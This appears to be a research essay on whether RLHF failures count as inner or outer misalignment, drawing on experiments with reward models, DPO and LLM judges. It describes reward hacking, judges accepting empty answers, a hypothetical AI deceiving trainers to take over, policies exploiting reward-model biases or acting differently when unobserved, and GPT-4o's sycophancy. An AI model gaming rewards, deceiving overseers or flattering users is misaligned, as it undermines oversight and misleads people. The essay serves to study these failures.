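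As a control, the experiment repeated the same training with the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task. It also tried a second reward model, RoboReward-8B. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1 percent.

| Source of the reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
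| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last change is within the margin of error. The starting policy, the task and the training method were the same in every row, so the additional wrong-object failures must come from the reward. This rules out the CoinRun agent's kind of failure, in which the policy does not pursue its objective. The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm without further training. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3 percent of trials with the starting policy, 24.2 percent with policies trained on Robometer, and 10.0 percent with policies trained on task completion.

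Developers commonly check that a reward model can tell successes from failures and that the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. If one picks a success and a failure at random from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gives the success the higher score with probability 0.85. When the failure is a wrong-object failure, the probability is only 0.54, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure hides this because wrong-object failures made up just 17 percent of all failures:

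0.85 ≈ 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91

Most other failures made little progress and were easy to recognize. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

Training made both successes and wrong-object failures more common because both scored well above average. Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures, but only 0.32 over all attempts. The best policy reweights attempts exponentially by score, so weak optimization makes an outcome more common whenever its mean score exceeds the overall mean. Wrong-object failures can therefore become more common even if they never outscore successes, as long as most other attempts score lower.

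Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions before training on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and leave a decoy cube alone. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy directly replaced stacking the target, and the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes. Robometer tended to give higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions. When a similarly colored decoy was in that position, the rule predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks, and they rose from 20 to 69 percent. With the same reward model and two other arrangements of the cubes, the rule predicted no increase, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18 percent to zero.

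The more familiar result also appeared in a restricted version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that determine the robot's movements. One training method concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns. Wrong-object failures then became dominant, and the success rate fell.

These results also measure u − r̂, because Luo and colleagues did not ask the people or tools that supplied Robometer's training labels to judge the new attempts. Reward model error is still the more likely explanation. When they changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer continued to score attempts that opened the middle drawer above those that opened the upper one. It had apparently learned to recognize an open drawer but not to check which drawer the instruction named. Labelers who could read the instruction would be unlikely to make that mistake consistently.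 Luo and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few examples of the right action performed on the wrong object. If so, correct labels would have been consistent both with rewarding any open drawer and with rewarding only the named one.

Their rule gave the right prediction in all nine of their main studies, including two with a modified reward, and they made seven of the predictions before training. Checking a reward model this way took at most 512 attempts by the starting policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But someone has to sort those attempts by outcome, and must think to count opening the wrong drawer as a separate kind of failure before the policy has learned to do it.

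## Definitions of outer alignment that give a different verdict

The argument that one model's inner failure becomes another's outer failure depends on defining outer misalignment as a gap between the training objective and what the designers want. Alignment researchers have defined the term in several other ways, and under some of these definitions the same failure would fall into a different category.

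One case is enough to compare these definitions. Labelers judged every pair correctly, but the correct answer in each pair was also the more confident one, so the reward model learned to reward confidence. During its own training, the policy sometimes gave confident wrong answers, such as the three paragraphs about Saturn. These answers earned high scores, so the policy adopted the style. The short correct answer scores 2 points higher than the Saturn answer on both intended value u and the labelers' score h, but 1 point lower on the reward model's score r̂.

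### Which objective did the designers choose?

*Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) defines the two failures in terms of behaviour. Developers train a policy until it earns high reward, then test it in a new environment without further training. If it behaves incompetently, its capabilities have failed to generalize. If it behaves competently but undesirably, the failure is outer when the original reward function would give that behaviour a high reward, and inner when it would give a low one.

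This works well for the boat race and the coin, where anyone can apply the written rule to a new situation. In RLHF, "the original reward function" could mean either r̂ or h. The failure is outer if it means r̂, because the reward model gives the Saturn answer a high score, and inner if it means h, because the labelers would give it a low one.

Some researchers state the same test in terms of three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is whatever best describes the system's behaviour. An outer failure is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and an inner failure is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. The policy in this case does what r̂ rewards, so its revealed objective also puts the correct answer 1 point behind.

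| Design objective | Ideal minus design (outer gap) | Design minus revealed (inner gap) |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's score, r̂ | 2 − (−1) = 3 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| The labelers' judgement, h | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − (−1) = 3 |

The total gap is 3 points in both rows, and the choice of design objective changes only what we call it. A handwritten reward leaves no choice, because the rule that trains the system is also the designers' attempt to express what they want. RLHF separates these two roles. The designers expressed their aims through the labelers and their instructions, but r̂ trained the policy. If the policy is the system, r̂ is the better candidate for the design objective.

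The choice is harder when training never produced the bad behaviour. In one hypothetical example, an AI system writes pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Programmers merge the useful ones, each merge earns the system a reward, and during training the programmers never misjudge a request. After release, the system builds farms where captive people spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. In a second version, the system had noticed that it was in training and wrote useful code only to win people's trust while it planned to take over.

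In an informal quiz of more than ten full-time alignment researchers, a majority called the failure in the shorter story outer, and almost everyone called the failure in the longer one inner. These answers are inconsistent, because the longer story only adds information to the shorter one. If the added detail makes the failure clearly inner, the failure in the shorter story must be inner or ambiguous. The classification depends largely on the design objective. The failure is inner if the objective was the usefulness of the code as a programmer would judge it, but outer if it was the probability that a person would click "merge", since the captives do click it. The training records are not enough to determine whether the failure is inner or outer, because no one built a farm during training and no reward was ever given for one.

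The inconsistency may arise because people answer "outer" when a description focuses on the training process and "inner" when it focuses on what happens inside the trained model. The wording could have the same effect in the case of the confident answers. "The developers trained the policy on a faulty score" sounds like an outer failure, and "a network came to equate confidence with quality" sounds like an inner one, though both sentences describe the same events. But the training records do help here, because the reward model actually scored answers like the one about Saturn.

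### Good and bad feedback

Another definition classifies failures only by the feedback supplied during training, regardless of what the designers chose. A failure is outer if the feedback on the training data was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the trained system still generalized badly.

The policy trained on its own answers and received r̂'s scores as feedback. Those scores favoured confident wrong answers, so the feedback was bad and the policy's failure is outer. The reward model received correct labels and generalized badly, so its failure is inner. If the two networks are treated as one system, the only outside feedback was the labels, which were good, so the failure is again inner. This definition therefore supports the argument directly, although the verdict still depends on what counts as the system.

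It also leaves open what counts as good feedback. The obvious standard is that feedback should reward good outputs and not bad ones, and the labels met it. A stricter standard would reward good outputs only when the system chose them for good reasons. By that standard, the failure in the longer pull-request story is an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded useful code that the system had written to deceive them.

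The stricter standard would also change the verdict on the reward model. Because the labels don't include reasons, a reward model that prefers an answer for its confidence gets the same credit as one that prefers it for its accuracy. By the stricter standard, the labels were therefore bad feedback even though all of them were correct, and the reward model's failure would be outer as well. The looser standard is closer to ordinary usage, since few people would call a set of correct labels bad. But the stricter one points to something the developers could change, which is how much information each label carries.

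The definition also doesn't specify how much bad feedback makes a failure outer, and real training data always includes some. If r̂ had overrated a handful of answers among thousands, and the policy had then become confident about everything, both the scores and the way the policy generalized would have contributed to the failure.

### What caused the behaviour

When a failure has more than one cause, Ngo suggests classifying it by the main one. A policy's misbehaviour after training is an outer failure if incorrect rewards were the primary cause, and an inner failure if the policy's inductive biases were. Ngo calls this classification rough, since rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a policy does, but he suggests making it more precise by asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few of them would have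 been enough, the failure is clearly outer.

Correcting the rewards is enough to fix the policy. In the earlier example, the starting model was four times as likely to give a good answer as a bad one, but r̂ scored the bad answer 1 point higher, and training made the bad answer nearly twice as likely as the good one. If r̂ had instead scored the good answer 2 points higher, which is the lead the correct answer should have here, the same training would have cut the bad answer's share of their combined probability to about 0.5 percent.

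The same test gives the opposite result for the reward model that scored an answer as a times its correctness plus b times its length. Training could not change a − b, so the model kept favouring long wrong answers over short correct ones. Reversing every label in the training data would have changed a + b but not a − b. No other change to the existing labels could have prevented the mistake either, though different starting weights could have. The same reasoning applies with confidence in place of length.

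The reward model's inductive biases caused the bad scores, which in turn caused the policy's behaviour. An investigator who traces the behaviour back only to the scores will call the policy's failure outer, while one who treats both networks as a single system and traces it back to the human labels will call it inner.

This test covers changes to existing labels but not the addition of new ones. A few hundred comparisons of short correct answers with confident wrong ones might have prevented the problem, and it is debatable whether to blame the feedback for lacking them or the network for failing to generalize without them. Ngo accepts that the boundary between inner and outer failures can move as developers find new ways to assign rewards. He considers this an advantage because turning inner failures into more visible outer ones is a step towards fixing them.

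Ngo's main definition, which he considers useful but less precise, concerns goals instead of behaviour. A policy has a goal if it internally represents a feature of outcomes that correlates strongly with how highly it values those outcomes. It is misaligned if the goals it pursues for their own sake correlate poorly with human preferences, and the failure is outer to the extent that different training rewards would have prevented it. A policy with no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. The confident policy's answers alone do not show whether it acquired a goal of sounding sure, in which case its failure is outer, or only a habit of style, in which case neither term applies.

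For policies that continue to learn after release, Ngo calls a failure an online outer failure if better rewards could have changed the policy's goals quickly enough to prevent serious harm. A confident style that disappears after a round of new comparisons would be a mild example. He sets no limit on how many training steps the change may take, and treats the distinction as a matter of degree.

### When every failure to generalize is outer

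Under most of these definitions, the reward model's own mistake is an inner failure. Wentworth (2020), in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, gives an argument that would make it outer. If a system that behaves badly in use was optimal for its training objective, then a bad system scored highest on that objective, so the objective was at fault. If the system was not optimal, the training process failed to optimize fully. Inner failures can therefore arise only from imperfect optimization, and any failure to generalize by a fully optimized system is outer.

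One of his examples is a virus that evolved among the rodents of a single Pacific island and spreads poorly on the mainland. The virus has no aims that could be misaligned. How well it reproduced on the island was a poor guide to how well it would reproduce elsewhere.

The reward model resembles the virus. A network that rewards only correctness and one that rewards only confidence can have the same loss on the labelers' pairs, but only the first is useful for scoring the policy's answers. Low loss on those pairs was therefore a poor guide to what the developers needed. By Wentworth's argument, the reward model's failure and the policy's failure are both outer, so the case contains no inner failure.

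Ngo objected in the comments that training never matches the conditions of use exactly, so in practice every problem that first appears after release would count as outer. The agent that ran past the coin would be an outer failure too, although its reward was flawless. Wentworth replied that training and use need not match, as long as the system is built to be robust to the differences that matter. They disagreed because Wentworth was judging the objective together with the environment in which it was applied, while Ngo was judging the objective alone.

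Wentworth later added an update to the post. He had come to think that his critics used "inner" for generalization error whether or not the system contained an optimizer. He found their definitions reasonable and their names misleading, and restated his claim in their terms:

outer alignment + no generalization error + full optimization ⇒ alignment

In this version, the reward model has a generalization error and the policy has an outer alignment failure. This is the original argument's classification, with "generalization error" as a plainer name for the reward model's failure.

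Another comment on Wentworth's post gives a test that separates the two networks more cleanly. A failure is outer if training generally could not have produced an aligned system, because a different system scores better on the objective. It is inner if an aligned system would also have been optimal, but the training data led the learner to a different optimum. The policy's failure is outer because the Saturn answer outscores the correct one under r̂, so a policy that always answers correctly is not optimal. The reward model's failure is inner because a network that rewards only correctness would have fitted the labels just as well as the one training produced.

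### Perfect training and unlimited data

Hubinger responded to Wentworth with a definition that doesn't refer to the training environment. An objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, is aligned. Under this definition, a failure that more data would prevent is not an outer alignment failure.

Whether the failure is outer depends on which network receives the unlimited data. If only the policy does, r̂ doesn't change, and more prompts and longer training would make the policy give confident wrong answers more consistently, so the failure is outer. If the reward model also receives unlimited comparisons, labelers eventually compare confident wrong answers with modest correct ones, r̂ learns to score the wrong ones lower, and the failure disappears. Only feedback error and ambiguity that no number of comparisons can resolve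 would remain.

"Unlimited" data has to mean unlimited variety. Wentworth objected that more data from one source does not help with inputs from another. The example of a and b supports this, since more pairs of the same kind would leave a − b unchanged. Another commenter explained that the unlimited data was meant to include every possible input, including those the system would receive in use. Wentworth answered that proportions would still matter. A medical scan may not contain enough information to determine whether a patient has cancer, so a network can learn only how often patients with such a scan have it, and that frequency may differ among the patients it is later used on.

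Preference data can have the same problem. When labelers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70 percent of the time, the best fit gives all three answers the same score only if the three pairs are compared equally often. If 98 percent of the comparisons are between A and B, and each of the other two pairs makes up 1 percent, the best fit puts A about 0.83 points above B, even though the labelers' preferences are the same and the data is unlimited in both cases. For labelers like these, Hubinger's definition gives no definite answer until someone specifies how often each pair is compared.

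*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022) makes a related criticism of the definition for reinforcement learning, where a learner's behaviour determines what data it receives. For example, someone who likes sweets and refuses to see dentists will never find out what a visit to the dentist is like, however long they live. Similarly, in RLHF with repeated rounds of labelling, answers that r̂ underrates disappear from the comparisons, so even an unlimited number of rounds would not correct the underrating.

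The wider version of the limit is also irrelevant to a policy that already exists, because its training used a reward model that had learned from finite data, not a hypothetical one with better data.

### Scores that training never issued

Some of these definitions depend on the reward that an answer would have received. In RLHF, anyone with the reward model can easily find this reward by running the model on the answer. One objection is that the reward was often not issued during training. In those cases it had no effect on the finished policy, so it is strange to use it to classify what the policy does.

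Suppose every prompt in policy training was about cooking, and the policy earned high scores for confident answers that were all correct. After release, someone asks which planet has the shortest day, and the policy confidently gives the wrong answer, Saturn. The reward model r̂ would overrate this answer if anyone ran it. Under Ngo's first definition, with r̂ as the original reward function, the failure is outer. But it is policy misgeneralization, because every reward the policy received was right, and correcting only r̂'s score for the Saturn answer would have produced exactly the same policy.

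The objection adds a condition to the third premise that the argument already needed. A gap between r̂ and what the designers want makes the policy's failure an outer failure only if the gap affected answers that the policy gave during training. The original case meets this condition. An audit that finds thousands of overrated answers in a reward model does not by itself show that any of them affected a policy.

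The objection also weakens the case for treating h as the policy's design objective. No labeler saw the Saturn answer, so the labelers' opinion of it is as hypothetical as an unissued score. Their judgements reached the policy only through what the reward model learned from the pairs they did compare.

This argument is weaker when the reward model stays in use after training. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a wrong score affects which answer is chosen, even if no similar case occurred in training. The same is true of an agent that can consult the reward model while planning.

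### Whether to sort failures at all

Some researchers think that classifying failures as inner or outer is misguided. Turner quotes an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he does not think one can generally look at a system and identify one part as outer alignment and another as inner alignment. Christiano mostly uses the terms for a two-step plan: develop an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that has internalized it. Others would drop the terms even for plans and instead discuss the quality of the feedback, the range of the training data, and what the model knows that its overseers do not. On this view, only a few cases, such as the boat race and the coin, can be classified clearly.

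Saying "the comparison data contained no confident wrong answers" is more useful to a developer than calling the failure "inner" or "outer", and people can agree on it without first agreeing on a definition. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (2023) similarly proposes listing every point at which a failure could have been prevented, whether in the reward function, the training environment or the learning algorithm. For the agent that ran past the coin, the list would include the coin's fixed position, a reward that might have been higher for reaching the coin quickly, and an algorithm that may have settled on one strategy too soon.

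A comment on that proposal contains the best defence of the older labels. Inner and outer alignment are at least meant to be parts of the problem that people could solve separately and then combine into a full solution, whereas a list of causes does not divide the problem this way. In RLHF, the division works if it separates feedback error, reward model error and the reward-result gap, since a policy affected by none of them pursues what the designers want. The labels also suggest different repairs. Developers can address bad feedback by changing it, and bad generalization by using more varied data or a network with different inductive biases. If the confident style is an outer failure for the policy and an inner failure for the reward model, the labels imply that a developer should fix the policy's rewards by changing what the reward model learns from.

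Turner's criticism goes further, because he rejects the plan as well as the classification. He compares a loss function to a chisel, which shapes a statue but need not resemble it. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for just lifting its front paws. If rewards work like this, developers do not need a reward that is accurate for every possible answer. Turner considers such a reward unattainable, and is 95 percent confident that any objective of this kind will have inputs that score highly for reasons unrelated to what the designers meant to measure. He also thinks it is unwise to build an agent that cares about its evaluations, since such an agent has a reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes.

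If Turner is right, a gap between the reward and the designers' aims is not always a fault. Shang and colleagues' simulation supports him, since wrongly giving a mediocre answer the lowest score led the policy to the best answer sooner. On his view, an overrated answer is also harmless if the policy never produces it, for the same reason as in the cooking example.

Even on Turner's view, the policy's training went wrong in the main case, because the scores reinforced whatever processes inside the network produced confident wrong answers. He grants that, other things being equal, it is better to reward good behaviour and penalize bad. The experiments on over-optimization also suggest that the accuracy of rewards matters, because the policies in them became worse as they earned more reward, without any sign that they cared about being evaluated. Turner's criticism weakens the demand for a reward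 model that is right everywhere much more than it weakens the claim that wrong scores on the policy's actual answers are a fault in its training.

The table applies the definitions to the main case, in which the policy gave confident wrong answers during training and the reward model overrated them. It uses the looser standard of good feedback.

| Definition of an outer failure | Reward model as the system | Policy as the system | Both as one system |
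|---|---|---|---|
| The design objective differs from the ideal one | Inner | Outer if the design objective is r̂, inner if it is h | Inner |
| Feedback on the training data was bad | Inner | Outer | Inner |
| Incorrect rewards were the main cause | Inner | Outer | Inner |
| Different rewards would have prevented a misaligned goal | Neither, unless it has goals | Outer if it has learned a goal, otherwise neither | Inner if it has learned a goal, otherwise neither |
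| A fully optimized system fails to generalize | Outer | Outer | Outer |
| The failure survives perfect training and unlimited, fully varied data | Not outer | Outer | Not outer |

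## Cases that are hard to classify

The argument applies to systems in which the reward model and the policy are separate networks, and people's judgements change the policy only through the reward model's scores. Many systems don't fit this description. Sometimes a single network does both jobs, or the reward model stays inside the finished agent. Sometimes the scores come from a language model that never learned from comparisons, or the policy has learned about the reward model's weaknesses.

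### A policy that implies its own reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the comparison data with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss, for a pair in which the labeler preferred y₁, gives

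L = −log σ(β log[π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)])

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the usual reward model loss, with β log(π/π₀) in place of the score. Every policy trained this way therefore implies a reward, which is high for answers that training has made much more likely.

Suppose β is 0.5, and the starting model gives the correct answer about the shortest day 40 percent of the time and the Saturn answer 10 percent of the time. After training, the figures are 35 and 20 percent. The implied reward is 0.5 × log(35/40), or about −0.07, for the correct answer and 0.5 × log(20/10), or about 0.35, for the Saturn answer. The Saturn answer's implied reward is therefore higher by about 0.4, although the policy still gives the correct answer more often.

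By construction, a DPO policy is the best policy for its implied reward, so it has no reward-result gap. When DPO appeared in 2023, some alignment researchers expected it to end the worry about policies exploiting reward models, because it has no separate reward model. Others suspected the problem remained in implicit form.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that over-optimization persists (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the trained models moved further from their starting models, their win rates rose and then fell. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to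 reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, though a quadratic curve did about as well.

With weak penalties, the policies peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The decline began within a single pass through the data, so repeated training on the same comparisons cannot explain it. The smallest model declined almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to over-optimization, as were models trained with IPO. Within each model size, the implied reward's accuracy on pairs of answers had no discernible relation to the quality of the policy's summaries. However, GPT-4 did not supply the original labels, so the fall in win rates may reflect both feedback error and bad generalization.

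Bad generalization is possible because the comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers to one prompt. One label ranks the first answer above the second, another ranks the second above the first, and no label covers the third. If the starting model gives the first two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50 percent therefore has the same loss as one that gives each of them 1 percent and the third answer 98 percent.

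In ordinary RLHF, these comparisons would leave the third answer's score undetermined, but in DPO they leave its probability undetermined. This can happen even without conflicting labels. When the researchers trained a small network on a single comparison between two paths through a decision tree, all three methods moved substantial probability to paths that nobody had compared.

The way a network computes its reward also affects how it generalizes. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained separate reward models and DPO policies on the same comparisons, starting from the same language models. On new comparisons from the same source, the separate reward model was more accurate than the DPO policy's implied reward in only 52 percent of the experiments. On comparisons from other sources, it was more accurate in over 90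 percent. Across five such settings, the implied reward's accuracy fell by 3 percent on average and 7 percent at most. Feedback error cannot explain the difference, because both kinds of model learned from the same labels.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced much of the difference to wording in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to reflect meaning. The implied reward depends on the probabilities of the answer's particular tokens, so training that favours one phrasing can lower the reward of another with the same meaning. In one experiment, both kinds of model learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement to answers that disagreed, and both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models still ranked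 every pair correctly, but the implied rewards were right only about 2 percent of the time, far below chance.

In larger tests with chat data, the implied rewards again tended to do worse than the separate reward models on paraphrased and translated answers, but they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The weakness Lin and colleagues found therefore depends on how the new answers differ from the old ones.

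Razin and colleagues also argue against a common explanation for the weakness, that a DPO model must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained a DPO model to recognize routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Its implied reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3 percent accuracy, but the model could not produce any valid routes.

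Premise 2 fails in DPO, because no stage of training uses a reward model's scores. If the labels are correct and the policy still learns to favour confident wrong answers, one network has generalized badly from good feedback, which is an inner failure in the broad sense. There is no second network for which it could be an outer failure. We could still say that the policy maximizes a wrong reward, but this reward is only another way of writing the policy's own probabilities, so it cannot have caused them.

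Training again has two parts when developers run DPO in rounds. A reward model ranks the policy's new answers, and the next round trains the policy on those rankings. Lin and colleagues compared rankings from a separate reward model with rankings from the first DPO policy's implied reward. Two further rounds raised the policy's win rate against GPT-4 from 10.1 to 13.9 percent with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1 percent with the implied reward. If the first policy generalizes badly and misranks the new answers, its inner failure becomes an outer failure for the policy trained on those rankings.

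### A reward model inside a planning agent

A planning agent keeps its reward model after training and uses it to choose each action. PlaNet, an agent from 2018, has three learned models: one estimates the current state of its surroundings, a transition model predicts how actions would change that state, and a reward model predicts the reward in each resulting state. Before acting, the agent generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses the totals to refine its plans.

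*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with a systematically biased reward model, and treats the result as goal misgeneralization. But when a language model trained by RLHF exploits flaws in its learned reward function, the paper classifies that as reward misspecification. The same mistake in the same reward model is therefore an inner failure if the agent plans with the scores, and an outer failure if the scores train the policy.

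They discuss the planner for a practical reason. A better transition model usually makes an agent more competent, but with a biased reward model it can make the agent's behaviour worse. Suppose an ordinary plan reliably leads to an outcome with a score of 1 and an intended value of 1. A strange plan has a 90 percent chance of leading to an outcome with a score of 4 and an intended value of −1. Otherwise it achieves nothing, and both are 0.

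If the transition model puts the chance of the overrated outcome at only 20 percent, the strange plan has an expected score of 0.8, and the agent chooses the ordinary plan. If the model gives the correct chance, 90 percent, the expected score rises to 3.6 and the agent chooses the strange plan, whose expected intended value is −0.9.

Premise 2 fails here too, because the agent's choices depend on the scores even though no policy is trained on them. An overrated outcome that never came up in training can therefore mislead a planner, but not an RLHF policy. Since the finished agent contains the reward model, it is natural to treat the planner and the reward model as one system and call the failure inner.

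This case is also closer to the strict 2019 definition of inner misalignment than the case of the agent that ran past the coin. When the reward model is combined with a search over plans, it supplies the criterion that directs the search. The match is still imperfect because PlaNet's programmers wrote its search procedure, whereas Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with optimizers that arise through training. Ngo and colleagues do not require the optimizer to arise that way. They count an explicitly learned reward model as an internally represented goal if it has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes.

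Some systems use one reward model both to train a policy and to choose among its answers. For example, developers might train a policy with RLHF, then release it with best-of-n sampling that uses the same reward model. An error in the reward model would then be an outer failure for the policy and an inner failure for the released system, which includes the reward model.

### A judge that learned from no comparisons

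Developers can also use a general-purpose language model as the judge and give it written instructions on what to reward. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer. The judge replies "yes" if the two answers match and "no" if they don't. The policy receives a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no".

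They discovered a fault in this method when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had consistently rewarded these answers.

The researchers then gave a range of judges ten empty answers, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:". The table shows how often six general-purpose models, all given the same instructions, accepted these answers on a set of factual and commonsense questions.

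| Judge | Accepted, average of the ten | Accepted, worst of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Premise 1 is hard to apply to these judges because nobody fitted them to comparison labels for this task. The closest equivalent to a correct label is the verdict a careful person would reach with the same instructions and reference answer. If we define h as that verdict, the feedback error is zero, since a careful person would not accept a colon as the solution to a problem. The whole error is then the difference between h and the judge's score.

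The differences between judges support this reading. Under identical instructions, Llama 3 accepted about two-thirds of the empty answers and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted fewer than one in a hundred, so the instructions alone cannot explain the mistake. They did contribute to it, since the judges made it substantially less often when the prompt left out the question and included only the two answers to compare. This suggests a practical fix, but it doesn't show that the original instructions specified the wrong task. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote among several verdicts, did not reliably reduce the errors and sometimes increased them.

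Additional training almost eliminated the fault. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 answers to an existing set of 160,000 graded ones. Each added answer contained only the opening sentence of a solution and was marked wrong. They trained two Qwen models on the combined data, and both then rejected nearly all the empty answers, even though none of these had appeared in the added examples. The smaller model still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, so it had not just learned to reject more of everything.

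The original 160,000 grades came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which accepted half of the empty answers in the table. Yet an earlier judge trained on those grades alone accepted only 0.1 percent of the empty answers on the same questions, though on another test set it accepted some of them more than 10 percent of the time. The earlier judge probably did better because the graded answers were mostly real attempts, which the larger model could judge well. A fallible judge can therefore supply fairly good training labels if it grades answers it can judge well.

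"Misgeneralization" describes the prompted judge's mistake only loosely. Its developers trained it to follow instructions in general, and it failed to apply that skill to an unusual case. But we don't know whether its training included correct examples of grading, so we can't say that it learned the wrong rule from correct labels. Llama 3 accepted a colon as the answer to 77 percent of questions, which looks more like a breakdown than the competent application of an unintended rule.

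The policy's failure is much easier to classify. The policy received rewards for empty answers during training, so its failure is outer whether the fault lies in the judge or the prompt.

### A policy that seeks out the reward model's biases

A policy might learn to exploit a reward model's biases in general, rather than only the ones it encountered in training. Suppose a reward model overrates confident answers and answers with bulleted lists, but training rewards the policy only for unwarranted confidence. The policy could learn to sound confident, or it could learn to do whatever reward models overrate. Both rules earn the same reward in training, but they lead to different behaviour if the policy also knows, perhaps from text about AI research, that reward models tend to favour lists. Only a policy that had learned the general rule would then start adding lists to get a higher score.

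Marks and colleagues (2025) built a policy of this kind to test methods for auditing language models for hidden objectives. It had learned to target reward model biases in general, including ones it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Because they built the policy deliberately, their experiment shows that such a policy is possible, but not that ordinary RLHF produces one.

The failure has two stages. In the example, the reward model gave high scores to confident wrong answers, and the policy learned from those scores. This is an outer failure. The policy then generalized more broadly than the scores required, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned to go right. No reward taught the policy to add lists, so the lists result from an inner failure that followed the outer one.

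Even if the reward model would overrate the policy's lists, that does not make the failure outer. As in the cooking example, the reward model never gave that score during training, so the score cannot have shaped the policy. The policy may also be wrong about the reward model. If this reward model gives lists low scores, adding them lowers the policy's score, so the failure is inner even when judged only by what the objective rewards.

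Researchers could try to distinguish the two kinds of policy by giving a policy a false description of a reward model bias and seeing whether it changes its answers to match. A policy with only a habit of sounding confident should ignore the description. Testing with biases that were present in training would not work, because both kinds of policy exploit them.

Correct rewards from the start would have prevented both stages, which is a good reason to consider the outer failure the root cause. But correcting the score for confidence later may not remove the broader rule, because the policy could drop that one habit and still exploit other biases it has learned. Ngo and colleagues describe a more troubling version, in which a policy has learned enough about its own training to exploit errors only when it predicts that nobody will notice. Penalizing the exploits that people catch could teach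 it to choose subtler ones.

The closest precedent Wang and colleagues cite is a 2001 experiment in which digital organisms evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards. They also cite more recent evidence that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can lead a language model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. If this happens in ordinary training, a reward model's errors could affect a policy's behaviour far beyond the answers the reward model scored wrongly.

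### OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o

The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users is hard to classify because its training combined several reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reinforcement learning uses signals such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer, and the developers choose how much weight each one gets. The update added a signal based on users' ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included more recent data.

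OpenAI reports that each change looked beneficial on its own, but its "early assessment" was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

A change in weights can reverse a policy's incentives even if every signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, while the signal from user ratings scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. The candid answer leads by 1 point if the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, but the flattering answer leads by 0.5 points if both weights are 0.5. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account doesn't give the actual weights.

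If the weighting was the main fault, the failure is more like the boat race than the feeding robot. People chose the weights by hand, and the combined objective would have rewarded the wrong behaviour even if every network had generalized well. The policy's failure would be outer, with no inner failure before it.

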